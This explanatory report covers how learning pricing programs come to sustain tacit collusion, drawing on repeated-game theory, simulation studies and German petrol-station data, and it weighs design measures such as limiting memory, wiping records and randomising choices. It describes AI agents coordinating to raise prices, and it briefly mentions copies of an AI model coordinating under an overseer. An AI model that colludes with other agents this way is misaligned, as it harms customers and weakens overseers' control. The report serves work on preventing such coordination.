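# Designing learning agents that cannot sustain tacit coordination

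## What tacit coordination is and what keeps it going

Tacit coordination occurs when several agents maintain behaviour that benefits them at a third party's expense, without having explicitly agreed to it. Economists call this tacit collusion when it happens in markets. For example, two petrol stations on the same road may keep their prices high for months, making drivers pay more, even though the owners have never spoken. According to *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026), concern that software could do the same dates from around 2015, and it grew as firms handed more of their pricing to programs that learn. Competition law is poorly placed to respond because authorities look for communication between competitors, and Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, point out that a firm adopting a pricing program on its own initiative breaks no competition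 statute in most jurisdictions.

Another response is to change the agents themselves, by building learners that cannot sustain tacit coordination even when it would benefit them. Designing them requires knowing what sustains that coordination. Most of the theory comes from repeated games, and most of the evidence comes from pricing programs.

### The two-price game

Two sellers each choose a high or a low price, at the same moment, in every round. The table gives one seller's profit.

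| | Rival prices high | Rival prices low |
|---|---|---|
| Seller prices high | 0.7 | 0 |
| Seller prices low | 1 | 0.3 |

In a single round, a seller earns more by pricing low whatever its rival does. It earns 1 instead of 0.7 if the rival prices high, and 0.3 instead of nothing if the rival prices low. Both sellers therefore price low and earn 0.3 each, although each would earn 0.7 if both priced high, as in the prisoner's dilemma. This competitive outcome is the Nash equilibrium of the single round, meaning that neither seller can do better by changing its own price alone.

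Repetition changes this, because a seller can make today's price depend on what the rival did yesterday. How much that matters depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much an agent values the next round's reward relative to this one's. An agent that earns x in every round, starting with this one, values the stream at x / (1 − δ).

The simplest threat is a permanent one. Both sellers price high until somebody undercuts, and from then on both price low forever. Fudenberg and Maskin, writing in 1986, credit the general form of this strategy to James Friedman. A seller that sticks to the high price earns 0.7 / (1 − δ). A seller that undercuts earns 1 now and 0.3 in every later round, which comes to 1 + 0.3δ / (1 − δ). Sticking to the high price is at least as good when

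0.7 / (1 − δ) ≥ 1 + 0.3δ / (1 − δ).

Multiplying through by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives δ ≥ (1 − 0.7) / (1 − 0.3), or about 0.43. This requires little patience, since an agent at this threshold values a reward next round at less than half of the same reward now. The threat is also credible, because a seller that expects its rival to price low forever can do no better than to price low itself.

More generally, coordination can last if an agent gains no more by deviating than it loses, after discounting, from the punishment that follows. In the two-price game, the gain is 0.3, and a permanent punishment takes away 0.4 in every later round. Milder punishments take away less, so they require more patience. Under the strategy known as win-stay, lose-shift, or Pavlov, a seller prices high if both sellers did the same thing in the last round and low if they did different things. After an undercut,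 both sellers price low for one round and then go back up. The undercutter gains 0.3 now and loses 0.4 in the next round only, so the discount factor has to be at least 0.75. This strategy requires more patience than permanent punishment does, but it lets coordination survive an accidental undercut.

Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, showed that ruling out coordination does not require checking every possible punishment scheme. He proved that any path of play sustained by some credible scheme of threats can also be sustained by a simple penal code. Such a code consists of one path for everyone to follow and one punishment path for each player. Any deviation by a player starts that player's punishment path, and deviating from the punishment restarts it. With discounting, the code does not need to "make the punishment fit the crime", so the only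 question is whether the worst credible punishment for each player is bad enough to deter deviation. In the two-price game, that punishment is low prices forever, because a seller can always secure 0.3 by pricing low. Therefore, below a discount factor of 0.43, no scheme can keep both prices high in every round.

The result depends on the players choosing simultaneously within each round. Mailath, Nocke and White (2004), in *When the Punishment Must Fit the Crime*, show how it fails when they move in sequence. In one of their examples, a player can offer two others a bribe totalling 10, split in any way, and cooperation requires both to refuse. Each must expect to gain at least as much from refusing as from accepting. If what follows a refusal is always the same, it has to be worth 10 to each of them, because either could be offered the full 10, but they have only 10 to share. What follows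 therefore has to depend on how the bribe was split.

By the folk theorem, which Fudenberg and Maskin proved for discounted games, sufficiently patient players can sustain roughly any outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone. Charging low prices forever is also an equilibrium, so high prices are possible but not guaranteed. We need experiments to find out which outcome a pair of learning programs will reach.

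### How learning programs get there

The program in most of these experiments is Q-learning, a rule that keeps a running estimate of the long-run reward of each action in each situation. The estimates sit in a table. In the two-price game, a program that remembers one round back faces four situations (both priced high, both priced low, it undercut, the rival undercut) and has two actions in each, so the table has eight cells. After taking action a in situation s, receiving reward r and arriving in situation s′, the program changes one cell:

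Q_new(s, a) = (1 − α) · Q_old(s, a) + α · [r + δ · max Q_old(s′, a′)]

The maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in the new situation. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, determines how much weight new experience gets relative to the old estimate. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95, and the estimate for pricing high after both sellers priced high is 10. The program and its rival both price high again, and the best estimate in the situation that follows is 12. The bracket comes to 0.7 + 0.95 × 12 = 12.1, and the new estimate is 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × 12.1, or about 10.3. If both sellers kept pricing high forever, the estimate would gradually rise towards 14. The corresponding value if both priced low forever would be 6.

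Besides updating, the program has to explore by trying actions that do not currently look best. The usual method is to pick an action at random with some probability ε and the best-looking action otherwise. For a single learner in a stable environment, Q-learning eventually finds the best policy under fairly mild conditions. This guarantee does not extend to two Q-learners facing each other, because each one's environment changes as the other learns.

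*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), the founding experiment in this field, put pairs of Q-learning programs into a simulated market with two firms, constant costs, and demand that shifts smoothly from one product to the other as prices change. Each program could choose among 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive level to slightly above the monopoly level. It remembered only the two prices of the previous round, which makes 225 situations and, with 15 possible prices in each, 3,375 cells. The discount factor was 0.95. The programs initially chose prices at random, then explored less and less, with the exploration rate falling towards zero. The researchers varied the learning rate and the speed of this decline over a grid of 100 by 100 values and ran 1,000 sessions at each setting. Each session ran until neither program's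 preferred price had changed in any situation for 100,000 rounds.

They measured the result with an index, which this report calls the collusion index, that divides profit above the competitive level by the extra profit full collusion would bring. It is 0 under competition and 1 under full collusion. In the two-price game, average profits of 0.5 would give an index of (0.5 − 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.5. Across the whole grid, the programs ended up with an index between 0.7 and 0.9. Nobody had told them to cooperate, and they had no way to communicate.

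Calvano and colleagues ran two kinds of check on whether threats held prices up, since high prices alone do not show this. The first removed the memory or reduced the weight on future profits that a threat needs. Programs without memory earned only slightly more than the coarse price grid would produce by itself. Lowering the discount factor to 0.35 cut the index from over 0.8 to 0.16, of which the grid could account for about 0.12. In the second check, they let a pair settle, forced one program to cut its price for a single round, and then let both follow their learned strategies. The other program cut its price in response. Prices then climbed back gradually, and in most cases the episode was over after five to seven rounds. The forced cut was unprofitable for the program that made it in more than 95 per cent of cases.

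Permanent punishment never appeared, because random exploration would sooner or later lead one program to undercut, and both would then be stuck at low prices. The punishments that survived were temporary, so prices could recover after such accidents. After a small price cut, both programs unexpectedly went lower still before recovering. The paper takes this as a sign of punishment, because a system merely drifting back to its resting point would not cut prices further first.

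The pattern weakened but persisted with more firms, with an index of 0.64 for three firms and 0.56 for four. The pattern was also specific to the pair. When the researchers paired settled programs with new partners, the index dropped from 0.85 to about 0.2. It then rose again in less than a tenth of the original learning time, though not quite to the old level.

### Too slow, too contrived?

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) give the most thorough critique of this experiment in *Artificial Collusion*. They first point out that, at a discount factor of 0.95, everything a firm earns after round 165 adds less than a tenth of one per cent to the total it is meant to maximise. The programs needed at least 400,000 rounds to settle, so the collusive profits are worth practically nothing by the firms' own objective. The profits that do count come from the early rounds, when the programs choose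 prices almost entirely at random, and random pricing earned more than competitive pricing only because most of the 15 available prices were above the competitive one.

They found the cause of the slowness by cutting the menu to two prices, which gave it the same structure as the two-price game. While a rival explores heavily, its next move is mostly random, so a threat can do little to influence it. With their payoffs, permanent punishment becomes an equilibrium only once the exploration rate has fallen below about 52 per cent, and win-stay, lose-shift only below about 29 per cent. In their simulations, exploration fell to those rates at rounds 6,633 and 12,308. After that, both programs still had to choose the high price by chance in the same round several times before either one's estimates drifted back. In the end, 41 per cent of the pairs settled on win-stay, lose-shift, 2.4 per cent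 on permanent punishment and 3.6 per cent on low prices throughout. The other 53 per cent reached combinations that were not equilibria. Yet both sellers priced high about three quarters of the time, so a good part of the high pricing cannot have rested on mutually optimal threats.

Den Boer and colleagues also doubt that a forced price cut can identify a threat. In their counterexample, one seller answers an undercut with a low price, while the other never retaliates but happens to stay low for one extra round after undercutting. Forcing the second seller to cut its price produces what looks just like punishment followed by forgiveness, but the first seller could undercut at any time without being punished. They also question why two firms would both pick this algorithm. They set a Q-learner against Exp3, a standard method that gradually shifts probability towards actions that have paid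 well. At a discount factor of 0.9999, a version of the collusion index based on discounted profits from the first round onwards fell from 0.49 to 0.26 for the Q-learner, while the firm using Exp3 got 0.62.

Later work has weakened the complaint about speed somewhat. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used a more modern kind of learner that chooses from a continuous range of prices, and found that it can reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 rounds. That is still about 300 times the horizon of 165, though the comparison is loose because Frick's programs maximise average profit and do not discount. In 36 per cent of the simulations, learned punishments made a one-round deviation unprofitable. In the rest, undercutting would typically have been profitable, but only by hundredths of a per cent. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's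 Dilemma* (2023) proves that Q-learning can converge to win-stay, lose-shift in games with the payoff ordering of the two-price game.

The objection to calling these responses threats has gained support. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) tests settled Q-learners for the features of a real punishment scheme and does not find them. The learners' response does not depend on which deviation triggered it or on the opponent. The return to high prices had looked like forgiveness, but it would follow any disturbance in a system with a single resting point. The table of estimates could have held a proper punishment rule, since rules built by hand fit into it exactly, but the programs did not learn one. Calvano and colleagues had also reported that their programs almost never played optimally in situations far from the settled path. Their first check still stands, however. The high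 prices largely disappeared when the programs lacked memory or patience, so something in the way the programs respond to past prices was sustaining them, whether or not it counts as a threat.

### The petrol stations

The objection that laboratory experiments are contrived is easier to answer with evidence from real markets. The best such evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. German stations must report every price change to a public authority in real time, so rivals' software and economists can both track prices almost perfectly.

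In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) had no list of which stations used the software, so they inferred it from sudden breaks in a station's behaviour, such as how many times a day it changed its price or how fast it reacted to competitors. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two such breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About a fifth of stations qualified, most of them in the summer of 2017. Stations that adopt may differ from those that do not, so the researchers used the adoption rate across a station's brand to isolate the part of the decision that came from headquarters. According to Clark and Ershov's summary, adoption raised margins by roughly 15 per cent, but stations without a local competitor saw no such increase. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, by almost 40 per cent compared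 with markets where none did.

Better forecasting of demand does not easily explain that last pattern, because it ought to help a lone station as much as one with rivals. The pattern also fits poorly with the idea that fast software raises prices without any collusion. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), Brown and MacKay showed that prices can rise for all sellers when only some have the faster technology, but in Germany one adopter among two or three stations made no difference. Where all had adopted, a station became more likely to match a competitor's price cut at once, but no more likely to follow an increase. An earlier draft by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), with somewhat different estimates, found that margins began to rise only about a year after the whole market had adopted, as one would expect if the software had to learn.

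Even at ten price changes a day, a petrol station goes through only 3,650 rounds a year, far short of the 400,000 that Q-learning needed. Either commercial software learns far faster than Q-learning, which is possible because vendors train it on historical data first, or the margins rose for some other reason. Nobody outside the vendors has seen the programs, and nobody knows whether neighbouring stations were running the same one. If they were, the software could have worked as a hub connecting them. The petrol station evidence is persuasive against the claim that algorithmic coordination is too contrived to matter, but it gives much less support to the idea that Calvano and colleagues had found the mechanism.

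### Three routes, and where a designer can intervene

Agents can arrive at high prices in several distinct ways. The textbook one is the threat of punishment, which works only if agents can observe what others did, remember it and give weight to payoffs in later rounds.

Agents can also come to coordinate through the learning process itself, without any threat. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, call this spurious collusion, in which programs keep their prices up because they have not learned that undercutting would be profitable. One cause is the way they explore. Some programs start with profit estimates that are far too high, so each price they try earns less than estimated and they move on to another, until the estimates match what they actually earn. They never try prices at random, and may settle on one without testing again whether a lower price would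 earn more. In the simulations, programs of this type with no memory ended up charging well above cost. Memoryless programs that explored at random instead almost always came down to the lowest price that still made a profit. Simpler programs known as bandit learners, which only track how profitable each price has been, can also come to coordinate.

The remaining route is a shared default or a shared way of reasoning. Two copies of one program with the same information make the same choice, so neither undercuts the other, and they get either 0.7 each or 0.3 each. They might arrive at the high price because of a vendor's default setting, or because each copy takes into account that the other will do the same. The second possibility also arises for copies of an AI model working under an overseer. In real markets, this kind of coordination can be hard to separate from a less tacit kind. Clark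 and Ershov mention more than 20 lawsuits from 2022 and 2023 against RealPage, whose software helps landlords set rents. The plaintiffs allege that landlords coordinated through the software, with the vendor as the hub.

A designer can intervene at several points, and the inequality for the two-price game indicates what each intervention does. Limiting the agents' memory breaks the link between an undercut and the response to it. Randomness in the agents' choices or in what they see of each other makes that response less reliable and its cause harder to identify. Changing the rewards alters the 0.3 gain, the 0.4 loss, or the weight given to the future. The rules of the game determine who meets whom, how often, and who can react to whose price.

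Most of these interventions were designed to counter threats, and a method that blocks one route to high prices can leave the others open. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) adds a penalty to the agent's own learning rule, but its stated guarantee covers only collusion sustained by threats. Removing memory makes punishment impossible, yet the memoryless programs with inflated starting estimates still priced high. Random exploration prevented this, but when Calvano and colleagues gave the randomly exploring programs one round of memory and enough patience, they earned more than 80 per cent of monopoly profits and punished undercutting. Two identical programs with the same high default price can charge it without memory or patience.

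## Limiting what agents remember

A seller can punish undercutting only if it behaves differently after an undercut than it would have otherwise. This requires something it consults, such as a list of past prices or a single flag, to differ between the two cases. If nothing differs, the seller charges the same price next time either way, and the rival keeps the 0.3 it gained. Two sellers that have no record of the past and choose optimally therefore price low in every round of the two-price game.

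Sellers can punish an undercut permanently even if they remember only the previous round. Suppose each seller prices high if both priced high in that round, and low otherwise. After an undercut, both price low. A round later they remember only those low prices, so they price low again, and so on forever. To sustain high prices, this rule requires a discount factor of 0.43, the same as with perfect memory. Limiting sellers to one round of memory would therefore not rule out high prices in this game.

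### How forgetting unravels a threat

In some other games, any fixed limit on memory is enough. The strongest theorem of this kind is in *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory* (Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris, 2013). It requires that only one player moves at a time, that all players except possibly one forget events more than a fixed number of rounds back, and that each player's payoffs include a small random part, redrawn each time, that only that player sees.

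Under these conditions, players in equilibrium respond only to what still affects payoffs, which economists call Markov behaviour. Reacting to a price that a rival is still charging is Markov, because that price affects today's profits. In the two-price game, yesterday's prices don't affect today's profits, so every punishment is a response to history that has no bearing on payoffs. The theorem rules out such responses where it applies.

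The argument depends on the private shocks. Bhaskar and colleagues defend them by pointing out that a model only approximates the real payoffs. If an equilibrium disappears when payoffs change slightly, there is little reason to expect it in practice.

The main example is the chain-store game. An incumbent shop faces a new potential entrant in each round. The entrant decides whether to come in, and if it does, the incumbent either accommodates it or fights a price war. We can give the incumbent 1 if nobody enters, 0 if it accommodates and −c if it fights. The entrant gains as much from accommodation as it loses from a fight, and gets nothing if it stays out. Each entrant plays once and sees only the previous round, while the incumbent plays forever and remembers every round.

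The incumbent wants to deter entrants. Suppose they enter only if the previous round ended in accommodation. Fighting then lowers the incumbent's current payoff by c, but it keeps the next entrant out, which raises the next round's payoff by 1 + c compared with fighting again. An incumbent patient enough to have a discount factor above c / (1 + c) therefore fights every entrant, whatever happened before. Entrants should then stay out even after an accommodation. Under the supposed rule they enter, which is not optimal, so the arrangement is not an equilibrium.

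Randomising appears to make the threat work with one round of memory. If the incumbent fights entry half the time, regardless of history, entering and staying out are equally good for the entrant, so it is willing to choose either with any probability. It can therefore stay out after a quiet round or a fight, and enter with probability c / [δ(1 + c)] after an accommodation, which is 0.625 when c = 1 and the discount factor δ is 0.8. This probability makes the incumbent exactly indifferent between fighting and accommodating, so it is willing to randomise too. With these strategies, nobody ever enters.

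Adding shocks gives the entrant a small private bonus for staying out and the incumbent a small private bonus for fighting. Once somebody has entered, the incumbent's future payoffs don't depend on the previous round, because the next entrant will see only how this round ends. With the shocks, the incumbent is almost never exactly indifferent between fighting and accommodating, so it has one best action, which is the same whatever happened in the previous round. The current entrant can work this out, so it expects the same treatment after a past fight as after a past accommodation. Its own shock breaks any tie, so it ignores the previous round too. Fighting therefore deters nobody, and if the shocks are small enough, the incumbent always accommodates and every entrant comes in.

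The same reasoning applies to longer memories. The last player who can see an event knows that nobody later will react to it, so this player has no reason to react either. The second-to-last player then has no reason to react, and so on back to the event itself. *Limited Memories & Purification* (Pei, 2023) describes a similar case in which each generation decides how much to give the one before it. With full records, the young support the old because the next generation would otherwise refuse to support them. If records expire, the last generation able to see a refusal gains nothing by punishing it, and support falls to zero. Randomised strategies can restore support, but small payoff shocks remove it again. In principle, records that expire after a thousand rounds would have the same effect as records that expire sooner.

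### Where the theorem stops

Markov behaviour can be uncompetitive. When sellers take turns setting prices, each seller's price stays in force while the other moves, so a Markov strategy can react to it. Bhaskar and colleagues mention a model by Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole in which sellers can keep prices high this way. The repeated prisoner's dilemma with alternating moves also has a cooperative Markov equilibrium for some payoffs. So even where all its conditions hold, the theorem rules out punishment for past behaviour but not every way of coordinating.

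A more serious limit for pricing is that the theorem does not cover simultaneous moves. Bhaskar and colleagues show this with a version of the chain-store game in which the entrant and the incumbent choose at the same moment. If the entrant stayed out and the incumbent chose to fight in the previous round, both repeat those choices. Otherwise, the entrant comes in and the incumbent accommodates. These strategies deter entry with one round of memory, and they survive the shocks because both players strictly prefer to follow them. Each player conditions on the past because it expects the other to do so in the same round.

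The two-price game works the same way. Under the one-round rule from the start of this section, with a discount factor of 0.95, a seller that remembers two high prices expects 14 from continuing and 6.7 from undercutting. If it remembers anything else, it expects its rival to price low and would earn 0.3 less by pricing high. Both gaps are large enough that small shocks don't change the seller's choice.

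Shocks do remove some forms of cooperation here. *Purification in the Infinitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris, 2008) examines strategies with one round of memory that sustain cooperation by randomising. For almost every distribution of shocks, no equilibrium with one round of memory comes close to these strategies, although they survive when memory is infinite.

Moves count as simultaneous if each player chooses without knowing the other's choice, even if they choose at different times. Bhaskar and colleagues think their conditions fit decisions such as investment, entry and exit fairly well, and ordinary price competition less well.

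Unlimited memory also breaks the result, and it can take up very little space. In another of their examples, a one-bit flag records whether the incumbent has ever accommodated an entrant. The flag never expires, and everyone can condition on it. The theorem limits how far back an agent's memory can reach, not how much it stores. An agent that updates a one-line running summary every round therefore has unlimited memory in the relevant sense, even if it deletes everything else.

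Making a record less precise is no substitute for deleting it, because a vague record can sustain cooperation that unravels under a more precise one. Suppose players move one after another, and each can pay 1 to give its predecessor 2. If each player sees only what the previous player did, cooperation unravels and nobody pays. If each player instead sees only how many of the last two players paid, it can follow the rule of paying only if both did. A player who sees a count of one cannot tell which of them refused. If it believes the more recent one did, it cannot bring the next count back to two by paying, so it keeps its money. Bhaskar and colleagues show that this cooperation survives the shocks.

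### Short memories that still support cooperation

With simultaneous moves, by contrast, the general results suggest that limiting memory does not prevent cooperation. *Folk Theorems with Bounded Recall under (Almost) Perfect Monitoring* (Mailath and Olszewski, 2008) describes a simple rule for two patient players. They cooperate if the last L rounds were all cooperation or all mutual punishment, and otherwise they punish. Any deviation brings L rounds of punishment and then a fresh start, and no player needs to remember more than L rounds.

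In the two-price game with L = 1, the strategy is win-stay, lose-shift, which requires a discount factor δ of at least 0.75. With L = 2, an undercutter loses 0.4 in each of the next two rounds, so the condition is 0.3 ≤ 0.4(δ + δ²), and the minimum δ falls to 0.5. With L = 3 it is about 0.45, close to the 0.43 required with permanent punishment. A shorter memory therefore makes forgiving punishments, which learning programs tend to need, harder to sustain. But at the discount factor of 0.95 used in most pricing experiments, even L = 1 is more than enough to sustain them.

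Other patterns of cooperation are harder to sustain. Two sellers could take turns undercutting each other and earn 0.5 each on average, compared with 0.3 under competition. Suppose they remember the last M rounds and plan to price low forever after any break in the pattern. If the break happened exactly M rounds ago and every round since has fitted the pattern, both are supposed to price low. But the seller whose turn it would have been to price high can do so, and then the break drops out of memory and the profitable alternation resumes. One round earlier, a seller can anticipate this and so also has a reason to skip the punishment. The same reasoning applies to each round before that, so the threat of punishment fails, much as it did in the chain-store game.

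Players can still coordinate when their memory is limited. Mailath and Olszewski set aside announcement rounds at fixed intervals, in which the players' actions signal whether to continue the pattern or punish. Their general construction needs a shared clock. Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian (2011), in *The Bounded Memory Folk Theorem*, avoid this requirement by building recognisable sequences of actions into each path of play. They compare these sequences to "a set of rituals that have to be played every so often". They prove that patient players with finite memory can sustain approximately any outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone. The result requires no communication or randomisation, and holds even when each player has only a few actions.

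How much memory players need depends on how many actions they have. Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian (2009), in *Repeated games with one-memory*, prove that one round is enough for patient players when the range of actions is rich, because players can encode the whole history in small variations of their latest action. Sellers, for example, could encode it in the last digits of a price. With two players, the result also requires a punishment that works against both. With few actions, one round of memory sometimes supports no efficient outcome, however patient the players are. A designer who limits memory therefore has some reason to limit agents to a few prices too, although the two-price game shows that even two prices can be enough for coordination.

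Barlo and colleagues also discuss results that seem to contradict theirs. Liu and Skrzypacz found that bounded memory leaves only the single-round equilibrium when one long-lived player meets a series of short-lived ones, but this depends on players responding only to other players' past actions, not their own. Cole and Kocherlakota studied a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which players see only noisy public signals. They found that for some payoffs and signals, constant defection is the only equilibrium in which both players always follow the same finite-memory rule, however patient they are. So memory limits can prevent cooperation in simultaneous games too, but only with further restrictions on what players see or how they respond.

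A short memory can even make coordination more robust. Mailath and Morris (2006) studied players who observe the past slightly differently and so may disagree about what happened. If behaviour depends only on the last few observations, an old disagreement eventually stops mattering and the players can always coordinate again. If behaviour can depend on the distant past, one disagreement may permanently stop them from coordinating. Shortening agents' memories while adding noise to what they see could therefore protect the coordination that the noise was meant to disrupt.

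### Wiping records at random

A designer could erase records at unpredictable times instead of using a fixed window. Suppose that before each round of the two-price game, both sellers lose their records with probability w and start again at the high price. Play after a wipe cannot depend on play before it, so a punishment lasts only until the next wipe.

A seller that undercuts gains 0.3 now. It loses 0.4 in the next round if no wipe has happened by then, 0.4 in the round after that if there has still been no wipe, and so on. The expected loss is

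0.4 · [δ(1 − w) + δ²(1 − w)² + …] = 0.4 · δ(1 − w) / [1 − δ(1 − w)].

This is the original calculation with δ(1 − w) in place of δ. Wiping memory weakens a threat just as making the agents less patient would, but without changing how they value future rewards. The strongest possible threat fails once δ(1 − w) falls below 0.43. At a discount factor of 0.95, w has to exceed about 0.55, so the sellers must lose their records more often than they keep them. More patient sellers require only a slightly higher w, and 0.58 is enough for any discount factor below 1.

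Coordination that relies on weaker threats can be broken with less memory wiping. Under win-stay, lose-shift, punishment lasts one round, so coordination holds only if δ(1 − w) is at least 0.75. At a discount factor of 0.95, wiping memory in a little over a fifth of rounds is enough to break it. This threshold may be the more relevant one for Q-learners, which did not learn permanent punishment in the baseline pricing experiment, but relying on it would be risky for agents that can plan.

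This all assumes that both sellers lose their records at the same time. Suppose instead that each seller loses its record independently, and sets a high price if it has no record or remembers two high prices. If one seller loses its record after an undercut, it sets a high price, sees its rival's low price, and rejoins the punishment in the next round unless it loses its record again. The punishment ends only when both sellers lose their records at once. At a discount factor of 0.95, this rule still deters undercutting when each record vanishes with probability 0.6, and fails only at about 0.65. Agents can thus restore each other's memories without communicating. A petrol station's program could also look up old prices in any public database that keeps them, so erasing only the program's own files would achieve little.

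In theory, wiping agents' memories at known times disrupts coordination far more than wiping them at random. Suppose two sellers' records are erased every thousand rounds, and both sellers know when the next wipe is due. In the last round before a wipe, neither can be punished later for undercutting, so both price low. Both expect this, so they also price low in the round before, and the same reasoning extends back to the first round. Random wipes at the same average rate would lower the effective discount factor by only 0.1 per cent. But known wipe times have this effect only if agents can tell how close the next wipe is and reason backwards from it, and a Q-learner that remembers only the last round's prices can do neither.

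### What programs learn with little memory

Equilibrium theory does not always predict what learning programs do. Many pairs of Q-learners settle on behaviour that is not an equilibrium, so a theorem that rules out high-price equilibria may not rule out high prices.

The most encouraging evidence for limiting memory is still the baseline pricing experiment by Calvano and colleagues, in which agents without memory set nearly competitive prices. But remembering a single round was enough for agents to set high prices, perhaps because having many prices to choose from made up for the short memory.

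Siegieda (2026), in *Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion*, studies two pricing programs with different amounts of memory. Two sellers of an identical product take turns choosing a price between 0 and 1, in steps of one sixth. The cheaper seller serves the whole market, and equal prices split it. Joint profit is highest at a price of 1/2, where each seller earns 0.125. A program with one round of memory sees its rival's last price, and a program with two rounds also sees its own last price. The table gives the share of 1,000 simulated runs that settled on each outcome.

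| Outcome | One round each | One round against none | One round against two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both near 1/2 (monopoly) | 25.2% | 8.4% | 51.2% |
| Both near 2/3 | 3.3% | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| Both near 1/3 | 42.0% | 16.4% | 40.6% |
| Both at 1/6 | 0% | 74.2% | 0% |
| Price cycles | 29.5% | 0% | 5.0% |

Siegieda concludes that unequal memory stabilises collusion. This is right when a program that remembers one round faces one that remembers two. In that pairing, the monopoly outcome became twice as common and cycles nearly disappeared. In the few runs that still cycled, the program with the longer memory earned more than twice as much as its rival. The rival's last price is still in force when a program moves, so the programs could be coordinating by reacting to current conditions, which the finite-memory theorem permits.

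When one program had no memory, prices were also stable, but mostly low. The average price fell from about 0.42 to 0.23. The paper's discussion ranks prices in this setting above those when both programs remember one round, which contradicts its own tables. Siegieda calls the price of 1/6 slightly collusive because it earns each seller 0.069, compared with 0.061 in the most competitive equilibrium with alternating moves. But 1/6 is also an equilibrium price in a single-round game. If its rival charges 1/6, a seller earns nothing by charging less, because the next price down is zero, or by charging more, because it loses all its customers. Judged by the single-round game, removing one program's memory produced competition in about three quarters of the runs.

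The remaining quarter of the runs are harder to explain. If both sellers charge 1/2, the memoryless program's rival could cut its price to 1/3 and earn 0.222 instead of 0.125 for as long as the memoryless program kept charging 1/2. The memoryless program cannot look at the last price and respond. Perhaps the rival never learned that undercutting would be more profitable. Or repeated undercutting might lower the memoryless program's estimate for its current price until it switched to another one. The results do not distinguish between these explanations, but neither involves a response to a remembered price.

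The economist Joseph Harrington proposed, for simple simulated markets like these, prohibiting programs that base their prices on a rival's past prices. Programs could still use their own past prices. Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, tested such a rule in a version of the baseline experiment with five prices and stronger competition between the products. Each program could see only its own previous price. Across 100 simulations, prices still ended up closer to the monopoly level than to the competitive one.

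Courthoud then forced one program to undercut its rival for a single round. The rival could not observe the cut and kept its price high. The first program earned more in that round, but then punished itself by lowering its price further. It earned less for a few rounds and gradually returned to where it had started.

This makes little sense as a strategy, since the program could have kept undercutting without retaliation. It persists because of how the program explores. After a random price cut, the program's last price was low, and in that situation its table of estimates leads it to choose a very low price, which earns little. This poor result lowers its estimate of the original cut's value. The program would have to explore twice in a row to discover that repeating the cut earns more. If it explores in one round out of a hundred, it will follow a random cut with another random choice only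 one time in a hundred, and by then exploration is fading.

To check this explanation, Courthoud froze one program and let the other start exploring again from scratch. The retrained program learned to exploit the frozen one and earned more than before. The high prices had therefore come from the learning process, in which both programs stopped exploring at about the same time, before either had found the better strategy. Hiding the rival's prices blocks threats between the sellers, but it does not prevent high prices that arise this way.

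Removing the memory of past actions altogether does not guarantee competitive outcomes either. Waltman and Kaymak (2008) simulated Q-learning firms that choose how much to produce instead of what to charge. The firms could not communicate or punish each other, but they generally learned to restrict output anyway, although they usually stopped short of full collusion. Calvano and colleagues would not call this collusion, because they reserve the word for schemes that reward cooperation and punish deviation, but customers pay more in either case.

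A Q-learner without a record of past actions still has a kind of memory, because its estimates depend on every reward it has received, with older rewards counting for less. The estimates do not show who undercut whom, so they cannot support a targeted threat, but they can still lead two programs to the same profitable habit. Erasing the estimates every round would prevent this, but the programs could then no longer learn which price is best.

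## Making agents' own choices random

Two sellers can learn to price high even if neither knows the other exists. Suppose each keeps a running average of its profit at each price and usually charges the price with the higher average. If both choose independently and price high half the time, a seller that prices high earns 0.7 when the other also prices high and nothing when the other prices low, for an average of 0.35. A seller that prices low earns 1 or 0.3 in the same two cases, for an average of 0.65, so both learn to price low. But if their choices always match, each earns 0.7 when it prices high and 0.3 when it prices low, so both learn to price high.

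In the second case the averages are correct but misleading, because neither seller has ever learned what it would earn by undercutting alone. Sellers can reach high prices this way without threats or any record of the rival's prices, so limiting memory does not prevent it. Making each agent's choices random might prevent it, if the randomness stops the agents from synchronizing their choices.

### How closely choices have to match

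Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026), in *The Illusion of Collusion*, measure this with what they call synchronicity. Of the rounds in which a seller priced high, let m_H be the share in which its rival did too, and let m_L be the same share for low prices. In the two-price game, the high price then averages 0.7 · m_H and the low price averages 1 − 0.7 · m_L. The high price looks better if

m_H + m_L > 1 / 0.7, or about 1.43.

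If the choices are independent, the rival prices high equally often whatever the seller does. The two shares then add up to 1, and the low price looks better by 0.3 however often the rival prices high. But the rival's choices don't have to match the seller's perfectly to mislead the seller. If the two shares are equal, 72 per cent each is enough to make the high price look better. Douglas and colleagues prove that, in every game with this payoff ordering, the high price can look better only if the sellers' choices are positively correlated.

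*Bandits and Collusion* (Hansen, Misra and Pai, 2018) shows that the same bias appears when sellers choose from many prices and estimate demand. Suppose a seller's sales are a − b · (its own price) + c · (its rival's price), but the seller relates its sales only to its own price. If the two prices vary independently, the seller correctly finds that raising its price by 1 loses b sales, and two such sellers end up at the competitive price, a / (2b − c). If the prices always move together, raising its price by 1 seems to lose only b − c sales, because the rival's price rises too. Both sellers then end up at the monopoly price, a / [2(b − c)]. With a = 2.5, b = 1 and c = 0.4, the competitive price is 1.56 and the monopoly price is 2.08.

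### From no randomness to persistent randomness

Douglas and colleagues study bandit learners playing games like the two-price game. They count a pair as colluding if, from some round on, both sellers' averages are always higher for the high price.

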